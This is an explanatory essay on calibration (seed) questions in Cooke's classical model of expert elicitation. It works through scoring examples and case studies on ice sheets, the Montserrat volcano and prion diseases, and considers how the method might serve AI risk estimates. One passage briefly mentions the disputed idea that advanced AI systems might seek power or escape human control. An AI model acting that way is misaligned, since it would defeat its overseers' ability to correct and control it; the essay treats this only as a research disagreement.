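# Finding calibration questions for expert judgment on AI capabilities and risk

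## What a seed question is and what it must do

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining numerical judgments from experts, along with their uncertainty. Analysts use it when a decision depends on a number that nobody can measure in time, such as the toxicity of a new substance in humans. The practice took shape in nuclear engineering, where a 1975 study of reactor accidents by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission documented how it had questioned its experts and revealed large differences of opinion. Experts on a panel still tend to disagree, but a decision-maker usually needs a single answer.

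Regulators now want numbers of this kind for AI. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate systemic risks by "state of the art" methods, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that it does not define those methods. They see the growing use of expert elicitation in AI risk work as a response to the limits of available tests of AI systems.

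The simplest way to combine experts' answers is equal weighting, which averages them and counts every expert the same. Performance weighting counts some experts more than others, and it requires two kinds of question. A target question is one that the study exists to answer and whose answer nobody knows, such as the yearly risk of an AI-caused disaster. A seed question, or calibration question, is one whose answer the analyst knows, or will know soon, but the expert does not. Experts answer both kinds, and the analyst scores their answers to the seed questions and uses the scores to weight their answers to the target questions.

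Easier ways of giving experts unequal weights have done badly, according to Colson and Cooke's review in *Expert Elicitation* (2018). In six expert panels, the experts' ratings of one another tracked years of experience and publication records but not performance. Weights based on scientific citations could produce combined judgments with very poor statistical accuracy. Credentials don't guarantee much either. Of some 320 established experts in 33 studies between 2006 and 2015, only 87 stated ranges that fitted the true answers well enough to pass a conventional 5% significance test. Seed questions may also be useful to analysts who favor equal weights, who can use them to check how the equal-weighted average would have performed on questions with known answers.

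### The classical model step by step

The best-known method of performance weighting is the classical model, which Roger Cooke set out in 1991. For every question, seed or target, the expert gives a 5% quantile, a 50% quantile (the median) and a 95% quantile. An expert asked for the highest temperature next Saturday might say 14, 18 and 23 degrees. This expert sees a 5% chance of a value below 14, even odds of a value above or below 18, and a 5% chance of a value above 23.

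The expert's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles divide the scale into four bins, to which the expert has in effect assigned probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. The analyst learns almost nothing from a single seed, because the true answer can fall in any bin. Over ten seeds, an expert whose ranges are right should expect one true answer to fall outside the span from the 5% to the 95% quantile. Colson and Cooke calculate that, by chance, three or more would fall outside with probability 0.07, four or more with probability 0.01, and five or more with probability 0.002.

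The classical model refines that count by using all four bins. Let N be the number of seeds, let s₁ to s₄ be the shares of true answers that landed in each bin, and let p₁ to p₄ be the stated probabilities. The test statistic is

T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

The sum in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the shares match the stated probabilities exactly and grows as they diverge. If the expert's probabilities are right, and the seeds are many and independent of one another, T follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, because the four shares must add up to one. The calibration score is the probability, under that distribution, of a T at least as large as the one observed. This is a p-value, but unlike with most published p-values, a high one is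 good, since it means that the true answers give no reason to doubt the expert.

Suppose two experts, Anna and Ben, answer the same ten seeds. The true answers fall into Anna's four bins in counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1, so her shares are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. The two outer bins contribute 0.1 × ln 2 each, and the two inner bins contribute 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) each. The sum is 0.044, and multiplying it by twenty gives a T of about 0.89. Under the chi-squared distribution, this corresponds to a calibration score of about 0.83. Ben's counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six of the ten true answers lie outside his 90% ranges. His sum is 0.75, his T is about 15.0, and his calibration score is about 0.002.

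Hanea and Nane (2021) discuss the same two patterns in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*. They show that the best possible score with ten seeds is 0.83, because ten answers cannot split into shares of exactly 0.05 and 0.45. A score of 1 requires at least twenty seeds. They give a score on the order of 10⁻² for the 3, 2, 2, 3 pattern, but their formula yields 0.0018.

Calibration alone would let an expert do well by hedging. Someone who knows roughly how a quantity varies can state enormous ranges that hold the truth nine times in ten and help nobody. The classical model therefore adds an information score. For each question the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and, for a seed, the true answer, and extends it by 10% at both ends. The expert's probability is then spread evenly within each bin. If r₁ to r₄ are the fractions of the whole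 interval that the four bins occupy, the score for that question is

I = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

and the expert's information score is the average over questions. It measures how far the stated distribution departs from a flat one, which would express no knowledge at all. Hanea and Nane give examples for a percentage between 0 and 100. Quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.14, about twice as much. Width is only part of it. Quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 also score 1.15, despite the long span, because nearly half of the probability sits between 15 and 17.

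An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score. If Anna and Ben have equal information scores, Anna receives 99.8% of the weight and Ben 0.2%. If Ben's information score is twice Anna's, his share rises to 0.4%.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four bins | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Test statistic T | 0.89 | 15.0 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.002 |
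| Weight, equal information scores | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Weight, Ben twice as informative | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Weight, with a cut-off of 0.05 | 100% | 0% |

Ben would need an information score about 460 times Anna's to match her, which doesn't happen in practice. According to Colson and Cooke, information scores within a study usually vary by a factor of about three, while calibration scores vary by several orders of magnitude. Cooke intended calibration to dominate, so an expert can't make up for missed answers by giving narrow ranges, and information matters mainly for distinguishing experts who are about equally well calibrated.

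The last row of the table shows the cut-off, a minimum calibration score below which an expert's weight is zero. The analyst sets it by a rule described in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026). For each candidate cut-off, the analyst forms the weighted combination of the experts' judgments and scores it on the seeds as if it were one more expert, then keeps the cut-off whose combination has the highest product of calibration and information. With the cut-off, experts maximize their expected score over a long run of seeds only by stating what they believe. Ten seeds are not a long run, and Calleo notes that critics of the model have objected on this ground and to the sensitivity of the weights to the choice of seeds.

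The final result is a pooled distribution for each target question, the weighted average of the experts' distributions. The weights can change it substantially. Suppose the target is a percentage, and Anna gives 5, 15 and 25 as her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, while Ben gives 40, 50 and 60. With equal weights, the pooled median is about 35, which is outside both experts' 90% ranges. With weights of 99.8% for Anna and 0.2% for Ben, it is 15. If those weights come from ten test questions on other topics, the test questions have moved the median by about twenty points.

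Colson and Cooke's main illustration is a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes. Nine specialists answered thirteen seed questions about the lakes in 2006, such as the weight of the commercial fish catch, before US agencies released the figures. Their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to less than two billionths. Seven of the nine got no weight. The other two, with calibration scores of 0.45 and 0.097, got 65% and 35%; the expert with the lower score made up much of the difference by giving narrower ranges. The weighted pool had a calibration score of 0.93, compared with 0.044 for the equal-weighted average of all nine. Both scores were calculated on the same thirteen questions that set the weights, which favors the weighted pool to some degree.

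The scores are cruder than their decimals suggest. Hanea and Nane imagine an expert who gives the same ten ranges as Anna but places four of the medians exactly on the true value. A true answer equal to the median counts in the bin below it, so the numbers become 1, 6, 2 and 1, and the calibration score drops to 0.39. The expert who hit four answers dead on comes out worse. They recommend treating any score above about 0.05 as good and ignoring finer differences, partly because the chi-squared distribution is a rough approximation with only ten seeds. The weights, though, use the exact numbers. With equal information scores, 0.83 and 0.39 turn into 68% and 32%, a two-to-one preference that rests on an accident of counting. (The test also assumes that the seeds are independent, which closely related seeds are not.)

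### The conditions a good seed must meet

Weighting experts by their performance on seed questions assumes, as Hanea and Nane state, that this performance predicts performance on the target questions. Analysts can rarely check this directly, because they ask experts only where data are missing. Colson and Cooke report that only two of the 45 early studies Cooke and a colleague collected later produced observations of the target quantities. So the case for any set of weights depends on the quality of the seed questions.

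A seed question must ask about a quantity that someone has observed or will observe, and its wording must let that observation settle the answer. *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke and Goossens, 1999) distinguishes uncertainty, which observation removes, from ambiguity, which agreement on the meaning of words removes. If two experts read a question differently, their ranges reflect how they read it as well as what they know, and scoring them against the true answer is unfair to both.

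The expert must also not know the answer or be able to find it during the session. Colson (2016), in a set of training slides called *How to conduct a classical model study*, warns against questions that are "google-able". That leaves forthcoming reports, unpublished data, and new breakdowns of existing data. One of Colson's examples, from a study of breastfeeding and cognitive development, gives the average age at which breastfeeding ended in a large American survey of children (9.12 weeks) and asks for the average among the 1,583 only children who were breastfed. Researchers can get the survey's data, but an expert is unlikely to have seen that particular average. An expert who understands how family size relates to breastfeeding can still reason toward a sensible range.

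That example meets a further condition, that the seed draw on the same expertise as the target. Colson and Cooke give the population of Venice as the sort of question to avoid. Experts do no better than other people on almanac questions, and their results on them do not predict how they will do in their own field. Hanea and Nane want seeds in exactly the same format as the targets. They cite studies in which people who were better at stating ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another. Reviewers who do not accept that the seeds measure the relevant ability will reject the weights, even if the calculation is sound.

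Many target questions about AI ask whether something will happen at all, but quantiles apply only to quantities. Cooke proposed a version of the model for yes-or-no events in 1991, though Hanea and Nane report that few studies have used it and that it needs many more seed questions for a reliable score.

Finally, a seed should be neither trivial nor a matter of luck. Hanea and Nane want seeds that experts cannot answer from memory alone and that make them combine several sources of uncertainty, as the targets do. A question that every expert can answer to within a few percent does not separate good experts from bad ones. Neither does a question whose answer depends on a single chance event, because good and bad experts will both give a wide range, and whether it contains the true value will not depend on their skill. Some subjects may offer little besides questions that depend on chance.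 Colson and Cooke say that predictive expertise may not exist for outcomes that depend heavily on human behavior.

### Four kinds of seed

Seeds are usually classified by subject and by when the answer becomes available. The subject may be the same as the target's or an adjacent one. The answer to a retrospective seed is a past value that exists when the expert is asked, while the answer to a prospective seed is a future value that becomes known only afterward. Hanea and Nane, who call these retrodictions and predictions, rank the combinations as follows.

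| | Prospective (future value) | Retrospective (past value) |
|---|---|---|
| Same field as the target | Most desirable | Reasonably desirable |
| Adjacent field | Reasonably desirable | Last resort |

Their example of the best kind of seed concerns vaccination. Experts meet in November 2019 and estimate the share of unvaccinated children in Europe from 2015 to 2018, which the World Health Organization will publish that December. The target is the same share in 2030. The seed concerns past vaccinations, but it counts as prospective because nobody outside the organization can learn the answer before the experts give their estimates. The Great Lakes seeds worked in the same way.

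Confidential records are a source of retrospective seeds. For example, unpublished Dutch reports on salmonella outbreaks could provide seeds for a study of future infections in the same provinces, and those seeds would be from the same field. If the study were about infections across the European Union instead, Hanea and Nane would call the same seeds adjacent, because the label depends on both the seed and the target.

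Sometimes no seed from the same field can exist. One study examined how a parasite, *Bonamia ostreae*, would affect a particular species of oyster. The combination was new and there were no data on it, so the analysts asked about the same parasite in a different oyster and about a related parasite in the same oyster. Whether skill carries over from such seeds is an empirical question, and Hanea and Nane say the field doesn't yet know how well experts extrapolate to neighboring subjects.

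### Why AI strains every condition

Questions about dangerous AI tend to be about systems that nobody has built, so they resemble the oyster case at best. Seeds can come only from present systems, which are far from the ones in question. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report largely agreed that benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which developers score AI systems, need tailoring to particular risk scenarios. Jackson and colleagues themselves treat benchmark results as evidence that a capability exists, not as a measure of how likely or how damaging its use would be. An expert who is good at predicting benchmark scores may therefore have no special skill at the target questions. Even the wording of questions is often unsettled. In 2021 a group building a quantitative model of the risks from transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society, put off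 asking experts for probabilities. Its members reasoned that AI safety mostly lacks the concrete questions with near-term answers that other elicitation projects have. They began instead by watching how participants sorted cards with the field's terms into groups, since an analyst learns little from a date for "high-level machine intelligence" if the respondents mean different things by the phrase or reject it as a concept.

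Facts about present AI systems rarely stay unknown for long. Companies usually publish test results when they release a model, and people who follow the field share them within hours. A retrospective seed then tests memory, and the specialists whose judgment the study is meant to measure are the most likely to remember the answer. Prospective seeds avoid this, but researchers have to wait for the answers. Researchers must also decide whose expertise the seeds should draw on. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, admitted people with two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI laboratory or a policy institute, or with three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Participants then declared which of 24 risk areas they knew. The modelers of 2021 thought the right experts might be AI safety researchers, machine learning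 researchers, cognitive scientists or evolutionary biologists, depending on the question, and they suspected that generalist forecasters might be better than any of these at putting numbers on it. Seeds about the cost of training AI models would favor a different group from seeds about biology, before anyone had answered a target question.

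## Seed questions for ice sheets, volcanoes and emerging diseases

Earth scientists and epidemiologists faced this problem before AI researchers did. Coastal planners want estimates for the collapse of an ice sheet, and health agencies want them for the spread of a deer disease among people, but no one has observed either event. Analysts in these fields based their seed questions on related quantities that people had already measured.

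### Ice sheets: four seeds

The ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica hold about 99.5% of the world's glacier ice, enough to raise sea level by roughly 65 meters. Scientists have measured the gains and losses of whole ice sheets only since 1992, and models cannot yet reliably project future changes. Neighboring glaciers may respond differently to the same warming, and both Greenland and West Antarctica probably have thresholds beyond which ice loss becomes irreversible.

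For *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise*, Bamber and Aspinall (2013) invited 26 leading experts to take a survey in 2010. Fourteen answered, and 13 of those answered again in 2012. The experts gave 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for how fast each of three ice sheets (Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica) would be adding to sea level in 2100. The survey also asked about the ice sheets' recent behavior, for which measurements existed. Four of its questions served as seeds, and Bamber and Aspinall write that more would have been desirable.

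*Ice sheet contributions to future sea level rise from structured expert judgement* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) reprints one seed question from the earlier work. The question asks for the average climatic balance of Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps in 2009/2010, in kilograms per square meter. Climatic balance is roughly the snow a glacier gains minus the ice and snow it loses to melting. Glaciologists had measured the answer, and few experts would have known it by heart, but they could estimate a range from Iceland's climate and the losses of earlier years. An expert who remembered that the volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted in spring 2010 and spread dark ash, which speeds up melting, would have allowed for a larger loss.

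The weighted answers gave a median rate of 5.4 millimeters a year in 2100 and a 5% chance of 17.6 or more. Bamber and Aspinall assumed the rate would climb in a straight line from its recent value and calculated a total rise of 29 centimeters between 2010 and 2100, with a 90% range of 10 to 84.

The choice of weights mattered where experts disagreed about the present. In both surveys, experts judged whether the recent loss of ice was part of a long-term trend or a natural fluctuation. With equal weights, the group's probability of a long-term trend was about 60% both times. With performance weights, it was 34% in 2010 and 50% in 2012. In a follow-up, nine experts considered a world 3 °C warmer by 2100. Equal weights gave a median contribution to sea level of 58 centimeters and a 95th percentile of 112. Performance weights, which counted only two of the nine experts, gave 31 and 72. The analysts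 had set out to study whether the ice sheets might fail together. Allowing for that raised the 95th percentile by about 7 centimeters, while using performance weights instead of equal weights lowered it by 40.

Four seed questions are few, given how much influence they have. By the formula given earlier, an expert whose 90% ranges missed two of the four true answers, one above its range and one below, could still score 0.25, five times the usual threshold of 0.05.

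### Why present measurements were taken as a test

Seeds like the Iceland question make sense because the target combines processes that scientists already estimate for the present. An ice sheet's effect on sea level is the net result of snow accumulating, meltwater running off and ice sliding into the ocean (discharge). In the later elicitation, experts stated their forecasts as departures from agreed values for 2000 to 2010, so they were forecasting changes in quantities that had already been measured. An expert who can't give a sensible range for last year's melt is less credible about melt in 2100. Bamber and his co-authors add that climate modelers already do something similar when they give less weight to models that reproduce past Arctic temperatures badly.

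The argument is strong for melting but much weaker for collapse. Most of the alarming numbers come from a possible instability in ice that rests on ground below sea level, mainly in West Antarctica. A seed question about snow and melt on Iceland does not test what experts know about that instability. Between 2010 and 2012, the pooled upper limit for West Antarctica rose from 10.5 to 16.9 millimeters a year, although the central estimate hardly changed. Bamber and Aspinall interpret this as growing support for the view that the instability could begin this century.

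Experts who know the record well can also disagree about what it means. In the later elicitation, 22 experts judged whether recent trends in each ice sheet came from natural variability or from outside causes such as warming, and they could split their votes. For Greenland, the votes totaled 19.2 for outside causes and 2.8 for natural variability. For West Antarctica, they totaled 10.8 for outside causes and 11.2 for natural variability. Two experts could know the West Antarctic measurements equally well and earn the same calibration score, but project the trend differently because they disagree about what drives it.

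### The dispute over 84 centimeters

In *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*, de Vries and van de Wal (2015) challenged the 95th percentile. They reworked the experts' answers, reading some of them by eye from the published supplement. They objected to how the answers were handled afterward, not to asking experts.

One criticism of weighting is that it hides disagreement. The experts' upper estimates for the Antarctic ice sheets differed widely, and de Vries and van de Wal thought that "we do not know" was not far from the truth. The weighted estimates were also far above the middle of the group's estimates, because a few experts with very high estimates happened to have high weights.

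Another part concerns the step from three quantiles to a full distribution. Bamber and Aspinall fitted a lognormal curve, which has a long upper tail, to the pooled quantiles for each ice sheet. Because an ice sheet can grow as well as shrink, the curve has to be shifted:

Y = τ + e^X

Here Y is the rate of sea-level rise, X follows a normal distribution, and τ is the lowest value that Y can take. No expert had estimated τ. It sets the bottom of the range, but because of the exponential its largest effect is at the top. When De Vries and van de Wal solved for the τ that made the curve pass exactly through all three quantiles, the 95th percentile for total sea-level rise went up to 117 centimeters. When they set τ to −3 millimeters a year for every ice sheet, it fell to 70 centimeters.

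They then proposed a method that gives all experts equal weight and shows how much they disagree. For each ice sheet and each quantile, they fitted a curve to the spread of the experts' answers, drew many possible sets of quantiles from these curves, and calculated the total rise for each draw. The median of the 95th percentile was 53 centimeters, and half of the draws lay between 38 and 77.

| Treatment of the same experts' answers | 95th percentile, 2010–2100 |
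|---|---|
| Bamber and Aspinall's performance weights and lognormal fit | 84 cm |
| Same weights, curve forced through all three quantiles | 117 cm |
| Same weights, τ fixed at −3 mm a year | 70 cm |
| De Vries and van de Wal's method, all experts equal | 53 cm |

Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) answered some of these criticisms in *A commentary on how to interpret expert judgment assessments*. They corrected De Vries and van de Wal's clearly mistaken claim that the weights drew on the experts' ratings of their own expertise. The questionnaire collected such ratings, but the analysts did not use them.

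Their main argument is that the proposed method amounts to averaging the experts' quantiles, which performs badly. In the earlier worked example, Anna's quantiles were 5, 15 and 25, and Ben's were 40, 50 and 60. Averaging them gives 22.5, 32.5 and 42.5, a 90% range as narrow as each expert's own and centered on values that both thought unlikely. Averaging their distributions, as the classical model does, gives a 90% range from about 6 to 59, which reflects their disagreement. Averaging quantiles takes the harmonic mean of the experts' probability densities. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller number (for 0.01 and 0.99 it is about 0.02), so if one expert thinks a region unlikely, the combined distribution can give it almost no probability.

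Bamber and his co-authors also scored the average of the experts' quantiles on the seed questions from 33 panels held after 2006, including the ice-sheet one. These averages failed the conventional 5% test in 18 panels, and in nine of those they failed even at the 0.1% level.

Their algebra doesn't prove as much as they claim. They show that a flat line through the experts' average is one possible fit. But de Vries and van de Wal fitted a curve to the answers in order of size, and the best fit to a rising series is not flat. They also reported the spread around their result, which a plain average would have left out. The criticism still applies to the headline number. Fifty-three centimeters is roughly the median expert's 95th percentile, whereas 84 centimeters is the level that the weighted group as a whole gives a 5% chance of exceeding. Someone planning a sea wall needs the second kind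 of number, because the minority who fear a collapse may be right, and a median across experts barely reflects their views.

The authors say little about the fitted curve in their reply. They explain that their software needed no outside choice of a lowest value and concede that other distributions would be possible, but they do not explain why an exact fit to the same quantiles gives 117. They also don't discuss whether four seeds can identify the better experts. Instead, they appeal to the record of performance weighting across many studies, most of which had more seeds. De Vries and van de Wal (2016) continued the argument within weeks in *Response to commentary by J. L. Bamber, W. P. Aspinall*.

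### Ice sheets again: sixteen seeds and two panels

The next elicitation avoided several of these problems. In early 2018, 13 experts met in Washington and nine near London. They answered 16 seed questions and estimated accumulation, runoff and discharge for each ice sheet under 2 °C and 5 °C of warming, for dates from 2050 to 2300. They also estimated how the processes would vary together, for example how likely one was to exceed its median if another had. The analysts pooled whole distributions for each process, so they didn't need a lognormal curve.

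As is typical, some experts answered the seed questions much better than others. Bamber and colleagues list scores for 20 people, from 0.52 down to about one in 70 million. Eight scored above 0.01, the cut-off the analysts chose, and two of those eight together received 58% of the weight. The usual rule for choosing the cut-off would have kept only those two, but the analysts wanted wider representation, and keeping all eight reduced performance on the seeds very little.

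Almost all of the effect came from leaving experts out. The table gives the ice sheets' contribution to sea level by 2100 under 5 °C of warming, before the analysts added about 8 centimeters to account for the recent trend continuing. The upper two rows are calculated as if the ice sheets were independent, while the lower two use the experts' views on how the ice sheets' contributions vary together.

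| Who counts | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 experts, equal weights | 81 cm | 177 cm |
| Best-scoring experts only, performance weights | 51 cm | 130 cm |
| Eight experts above the cut-off, equal weights | 46 cm | 179 cm |
| Same eight experts, performance weights | 43 cm | 170 cm |

Among the eight, weighting by score and weighting equally gave nearly the same result. Dropping the experts who failed the seed questions cut the median by more than a third. For 2300, the median was 414 centimeters for all 20 experts and 250 centimeters for the best scorers. A seed set that only separates passable experts from poor ones can therefore provide most of the benefit of weighting by score, which is encouraging for anyone who doubts that small differences in calibration score are meaningful. It also means that the choice of what counts as failing matters a good deal.

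The analysts removed one seed at a time and found that the pooled result shifted little compared with how much the experts differed. The American and European panels, which met separately, also reached similar medians for 2100 under 5 °C, 48 and 42 centimeters, when each panel used its own best scorers. So the result does not depend on one question or one round of invitations. These checks cannot show that present measurements are a fair test of judgment about collapse, because removing one seed leaves 15 others from the same field.

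At the second workshop, it emerged that the experts had interpreted "discharge", a central term in the questionnaire, in two ways. They were all specialists with a shared vocabulary and an agreed table of reference values. Discharge is the ice that crosses into the ocean, but some of that ice already rests below sea level and adds less to the sea than its volume suggests. Four of the 22 experts had estimated all of the ice, and the rest had estimated only the part that raises sea level. One of the four had a large weight, so the analysts corrected that person's answers with the output of an ice-sheet model.

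Bamber and colleagues put the 95th percentile of the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2200 at 7.5 meters under 5 °C of warming, and they advise planners to consider a total rise of more than 2 meters within this century. The 2013 figure and these numbers come from different warming scenarios, so the difference between them does not measure how much expert opinion changed.

### Montserrat: calibrating scientists during an eruption

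In 1976, unrest at a volcano on Guadeloupe led the authorities to evacuate a large population for several months, but no major eruption followed. The scientists quarreled in public and lost a good deal of credibility, which gave volcanologists in the Caribbean a reason to want a formal method for eliciting expert judgment. *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (Aspinall, 2006) recounts how Aspinall and a colleague then proposed using the classical model in the next crisis. That crisis came in July 1995, when the Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat became active after 400 years. The volcano takes up a third of the island, which covers only 80 square kilometers.

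The target questions were the branches of an event tree, a diagram that splits the future into possible next steps. In the early months, the branches included whether the lava dome would keep growing, whether a large explosion would follow, and whether pyroclastic flows (fast, deadly avalanches of hot gas and ash) would reach the north or west of the island. The scientists gave each branch a probability for roughly the next six months, with a 90% range around it.

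Aspinall wrote the seed questions hurriedly in the first weeks. He wanted them to test how people reasoned about volcanic hazards more than their scientific knowledge. One was what percentage of volcano deaths worldwide pyroclastic flows had caused, and another was the approximate published cost of a well-known evacuation. Both drew on the history of past eruptions rather than the volcano in front of them. A forecaster would use the same history to learn how eruptions usually unfold and what they cost, but a well-read volcanologist might simply remember both figures.

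More than 70 scientists and technicians answered this set over nearly ten years. Their weights, calculated in the standard way, differed by a factor of up to 48,000. Few officials or colleagues would accept such a large gap between panel members, so Aspinall softened the test. The classical model lets the analyst multiply the test statistic T by a fraction, called the power, which has the same effect as using fewer seed questions. At a power of one half, the highest weight was 174 times the lowest, and at about one third it was 27 times the lowest.

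In the example of Anna and Ben, dividing T by three in the same way raises Ben's calibration score from 0.002 to 0.17 and Anna's only to 0.96. Ben's share of the weight rises from 0.2% to 15%, although his answers have not changed. Aspinall calls the power a modeling choice that the analyst should make deliberately. That is fair, but it means that the gap between a good expert and a bad one depends on what the people who commissioned the study will tolerate, as well as on the experts' answers.

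Aspinall gives no equal-weight forecast for Montserrat, so his account does not show how much the seed questions changed the result. A British study of erosion inside dams, which he also describes, gives some idea. The study's owners insisted that at least six of the 11 experts keep some weight. For one target, the median was 987 with all 11 experts and 1,470 with only the top six, while the upper ends of the ranges were 22,000 and 25,000. The shift in the median is modest compared with ranges that wide. Aspinall points out that the excluded experts had low scores and little influence to begin with.

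He admits that measuring calibration is perhaps harder to justify for volcanic hazards than for a more precisely defined field such as meteorology, and some volcanologists were reluctant to use the method at all. The procedure itself seems to have won them over. People stated their opinions semi-confidentially, which made it easier to be honest when lives depended on the answer. The procedure also counted the views of local technicians, who often saw more of the volcano than visiting professors did. In an interview published as *Building on Foundations* (2021), Cooke explains that the experts agree in advance to accept the combined judgment as the group's answer, without having to adopt it as their personal opinion. This suits a government that must decide quickly whether to evacuate.

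Six-month forecasts about the eruption could also be checked after six months, unlike forecasts about ice sheets, and teams repeated the exercise more than 70 times over 14 years. Bamber and colleagues cite that run as evidence of consistency, but consistent forecasts can be inaccurate, and a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability of 30% was right. Over so many rounds, the outcomes could have supplied seed questions from the same field as the targets, a far better source than questions written in the first weeks.

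### Diseases that have not yet reached people

Disease is a harder case than ice sheets or volcanoes, because the event experts are asked about may be impossible. Chronic wasting disease is a fatal brain disease of deer and elk that spreads through misfolded proteins called prions. Doctors have never confirmed a human case. In work from 2011 and 2012, Tyshenko and colleagues used the classical model to estimate the risk that the disease would pass from deer to humans.

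Seed questions about whether chronic wasting disease, a prion disease of deer, will infect people have to come from related diseases. Mad cow disease, a prion disease of cattle, did infect people and killed more than 170 of them in Britain. Scrapie, the prion disease of sheep, has been around for over 250 years without any sign that it infects humans. Experts who specialize in how mad cow disease spread to people would score well on questions about the British outbreak, while scrapie specialists would score well on questions about scrapie. If the two groups differ in their view of chronic wasting disease, the analyst's choice of seed questions influences the answer. Mixing questions about both diseases would be the obvious safeguard, although nobody knows the right mixture.

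Tyshenko and colleagues also asked experts to estimate the risk that blood and tissue would transmit XMRV, a virus related to one found in mice. In 2009 researchers had reported it in patients with chronic fatigue syndrome, but later work traced the findings to laboratory contamination, and the journal retracted the paper. The main uncertainty was therefore whether the patients had the virus at all. Seed questions about how related viruses spread through transfusions would not have tested experts' judgment on that, even if the questions were excellent and the best-calibrated experts gave well-judged ranges for XMRV's transmission rate.

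Antibiotic resistance is at the other end of the scale. Colson and colleagues used structured expert judgment in 2019 to estimate its future level. Hospitals have reported resistance rates for years and keep reporting new ones, so analysts can write seed questions like the vaccination question described earlier, where the target is a later point in the same series. These questions are a good test of whether an expert can judge how fast the series usually changes, but a poor test of whether they can foresee a break in it, such as one caused by a new resistance gene or drug.

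### What the same move would require for AI

In all these cases, analysts had no example of the event itself, so they tested experts on a mechanism or data series behind it, or on similar events elsewhere. How well this works depends on how closely the test questions are linked to the event. For melting ice, the link is physical, since the melt of 2100 will obey the same laws as the melt of 2010. For ice-sheet collapse, specialists already dispute the link.

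An AI analyst would need a target that breaks down into parts, at least some of which people have measured. One candidate is the yearly risk that an AI-assisted cyberattack cuts off a city's electricity. That risk depends on how many groups attempt such attacks, how long utilities take to fix a known flaw, how much AI speeds up the attackers, and how long a blackout lasts. Grid operators and security firms hold records on several of these. "How many days did the median utility in this group take to install a given security update?" is a fair counterpart to the Iceland question, if the figure is unpublished. How much AI helps the attacker matters most, but it has the shortest record and changes with every new model.

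The experts would also have to agree on the breakdown. The glaciologists disagreed about numbers, but they all accepted that accumulation, runoff and discharge together determine the answer. Researchers have no such agreement about how an AI system might escape human control. Some think advanced systems will tend to seek power, and others think this idea is confused. As with XMRV, they disagree about the premise, so they would draw different event trees. The analyst could not use high scores on seeds about present systems to choose between the trees.

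An analyst can also write seeds about the hazard in general, as Aspinall did for Montserrat when he asked about deaths and evacuations. For AI, these might concern the losses from past computer worms, the time regulators took to act after earlier industrial accidents, or the share of reported software failures that harmed anyone. Good questions of this sort are easy to find, and they test whether someone has a sense of how often disasters happen and how large they get. Many AI researchers would do badly on them, while many insurance analysts would do well. Whether that is a reason to listen to the insurance analysts about AI depends on how much the next disaster resembles past ones, which can't be judged from answers to the seeds.

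## Number, difficulty and dependence of seed questions in 45 past studies

Even if each seed question meets every condition described so far, the set may reveal little about the experts because it has too few questions, the questions are too easy or too hard, or they all depend on the same events. The best evidence on these problems comes from the collection of classical-model studies at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft). Cooke and Goossens released 45 of them in 2008. In October 2026, Calleo re-analyzed 45 studies from a version of the collection that comes with free software. Calleo's set overlaps with the 2008 release but is not identical, since it includes seeds about events in 2016. It covers 453 experts, who answered between 7 and 21 seeds per study, with a median of 10.

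### How many seeds are enough

An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time is badly overconfident. On ten independent seed questions, this expert still has a 15% chance of missing at most one, the number a well-calibrated expert would miss on average. The chance of missing at most two out of twenty is 3.5%, and of missing at most three out of thirty is 1%.

The calibration score reflects this because the number of seeds multiplies the test statistic. If the true answers to ten seeds fall into this expert's four bins in counts of 2, 4, 3 and 1, the score is 0.31, which looks fine. Twenty seeds with counts of 3, 7, 7 and 3 give 0.10, and forty with counts of 6, 14, 14 and 6 give 0.006, though the expert misses 30% of the time in all three cases. Scores from seed sets of different sizes therefore can't be compared directly. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material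 for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, which accompanies a 2017 paper with Colson, advises analysts to calculate both scores with the smaller number of seeds.

Most published advice treats ten seeds as few. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) collects some of it. Clemen, a critic of the classical model, suggested in 2008 that it probably needs more than ten seeds to perform well. Eggstaff and colleagues, who varied the number of seeds in past studies, concluded that more seeds give better estimates of the experts' scores, although extra seeds may at some point stop improving the combined judgment. Bolger and Rowe calculated in 2015 that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments, which is more than any panel will supply. That is a good reason to ignore small differences between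 experts, but distinguishing Anna from Ben takes far fewer questions.

Cooke also checked whether the number of seeds affected scores in 33 studies with seven to 17 seeds. Performance-weighted combinations scored somewhat better in studies with more seeds, while equal-weighted ones showed no trend. Adding seeds makes the test stricter, which should lower all scores, and Cooke presumes this would show up with longer lists. The finding mildly supports longer lists, but the same seeds were used to set the weights and score the combinations.

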